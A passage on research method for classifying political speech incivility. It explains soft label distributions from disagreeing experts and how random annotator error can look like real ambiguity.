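When experts disagree for good reasons, a researcher can keep the *label distribution* instead of a single label. A speech that six in ten experts call uncivil gets a value of 0.6, and a model scores well if its own value is close to that. The correction formulas work with these fractions as they do with zeros and ones. In the earlier example, the corrected share would be 22%, the chance that a randomly chosen expert would call a randomly chosen speech uncivil.

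This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result still depends on who the experts are. If they all miss the sarcasm in a speech, the value for that speech will be zero, and the researcher will see no disagreement that could reveal the mistake.

A split vote also doesn't prove that a speech is ambiguous. Three experts who each mislabel a random 5% of speeches will disagree on about 14% of them, even if every speech has only one reasonable reading. Asking the experts to explain their labels, or to label the same speeches again weeks later, can help separate careless mistakes from real differences in interpretation.
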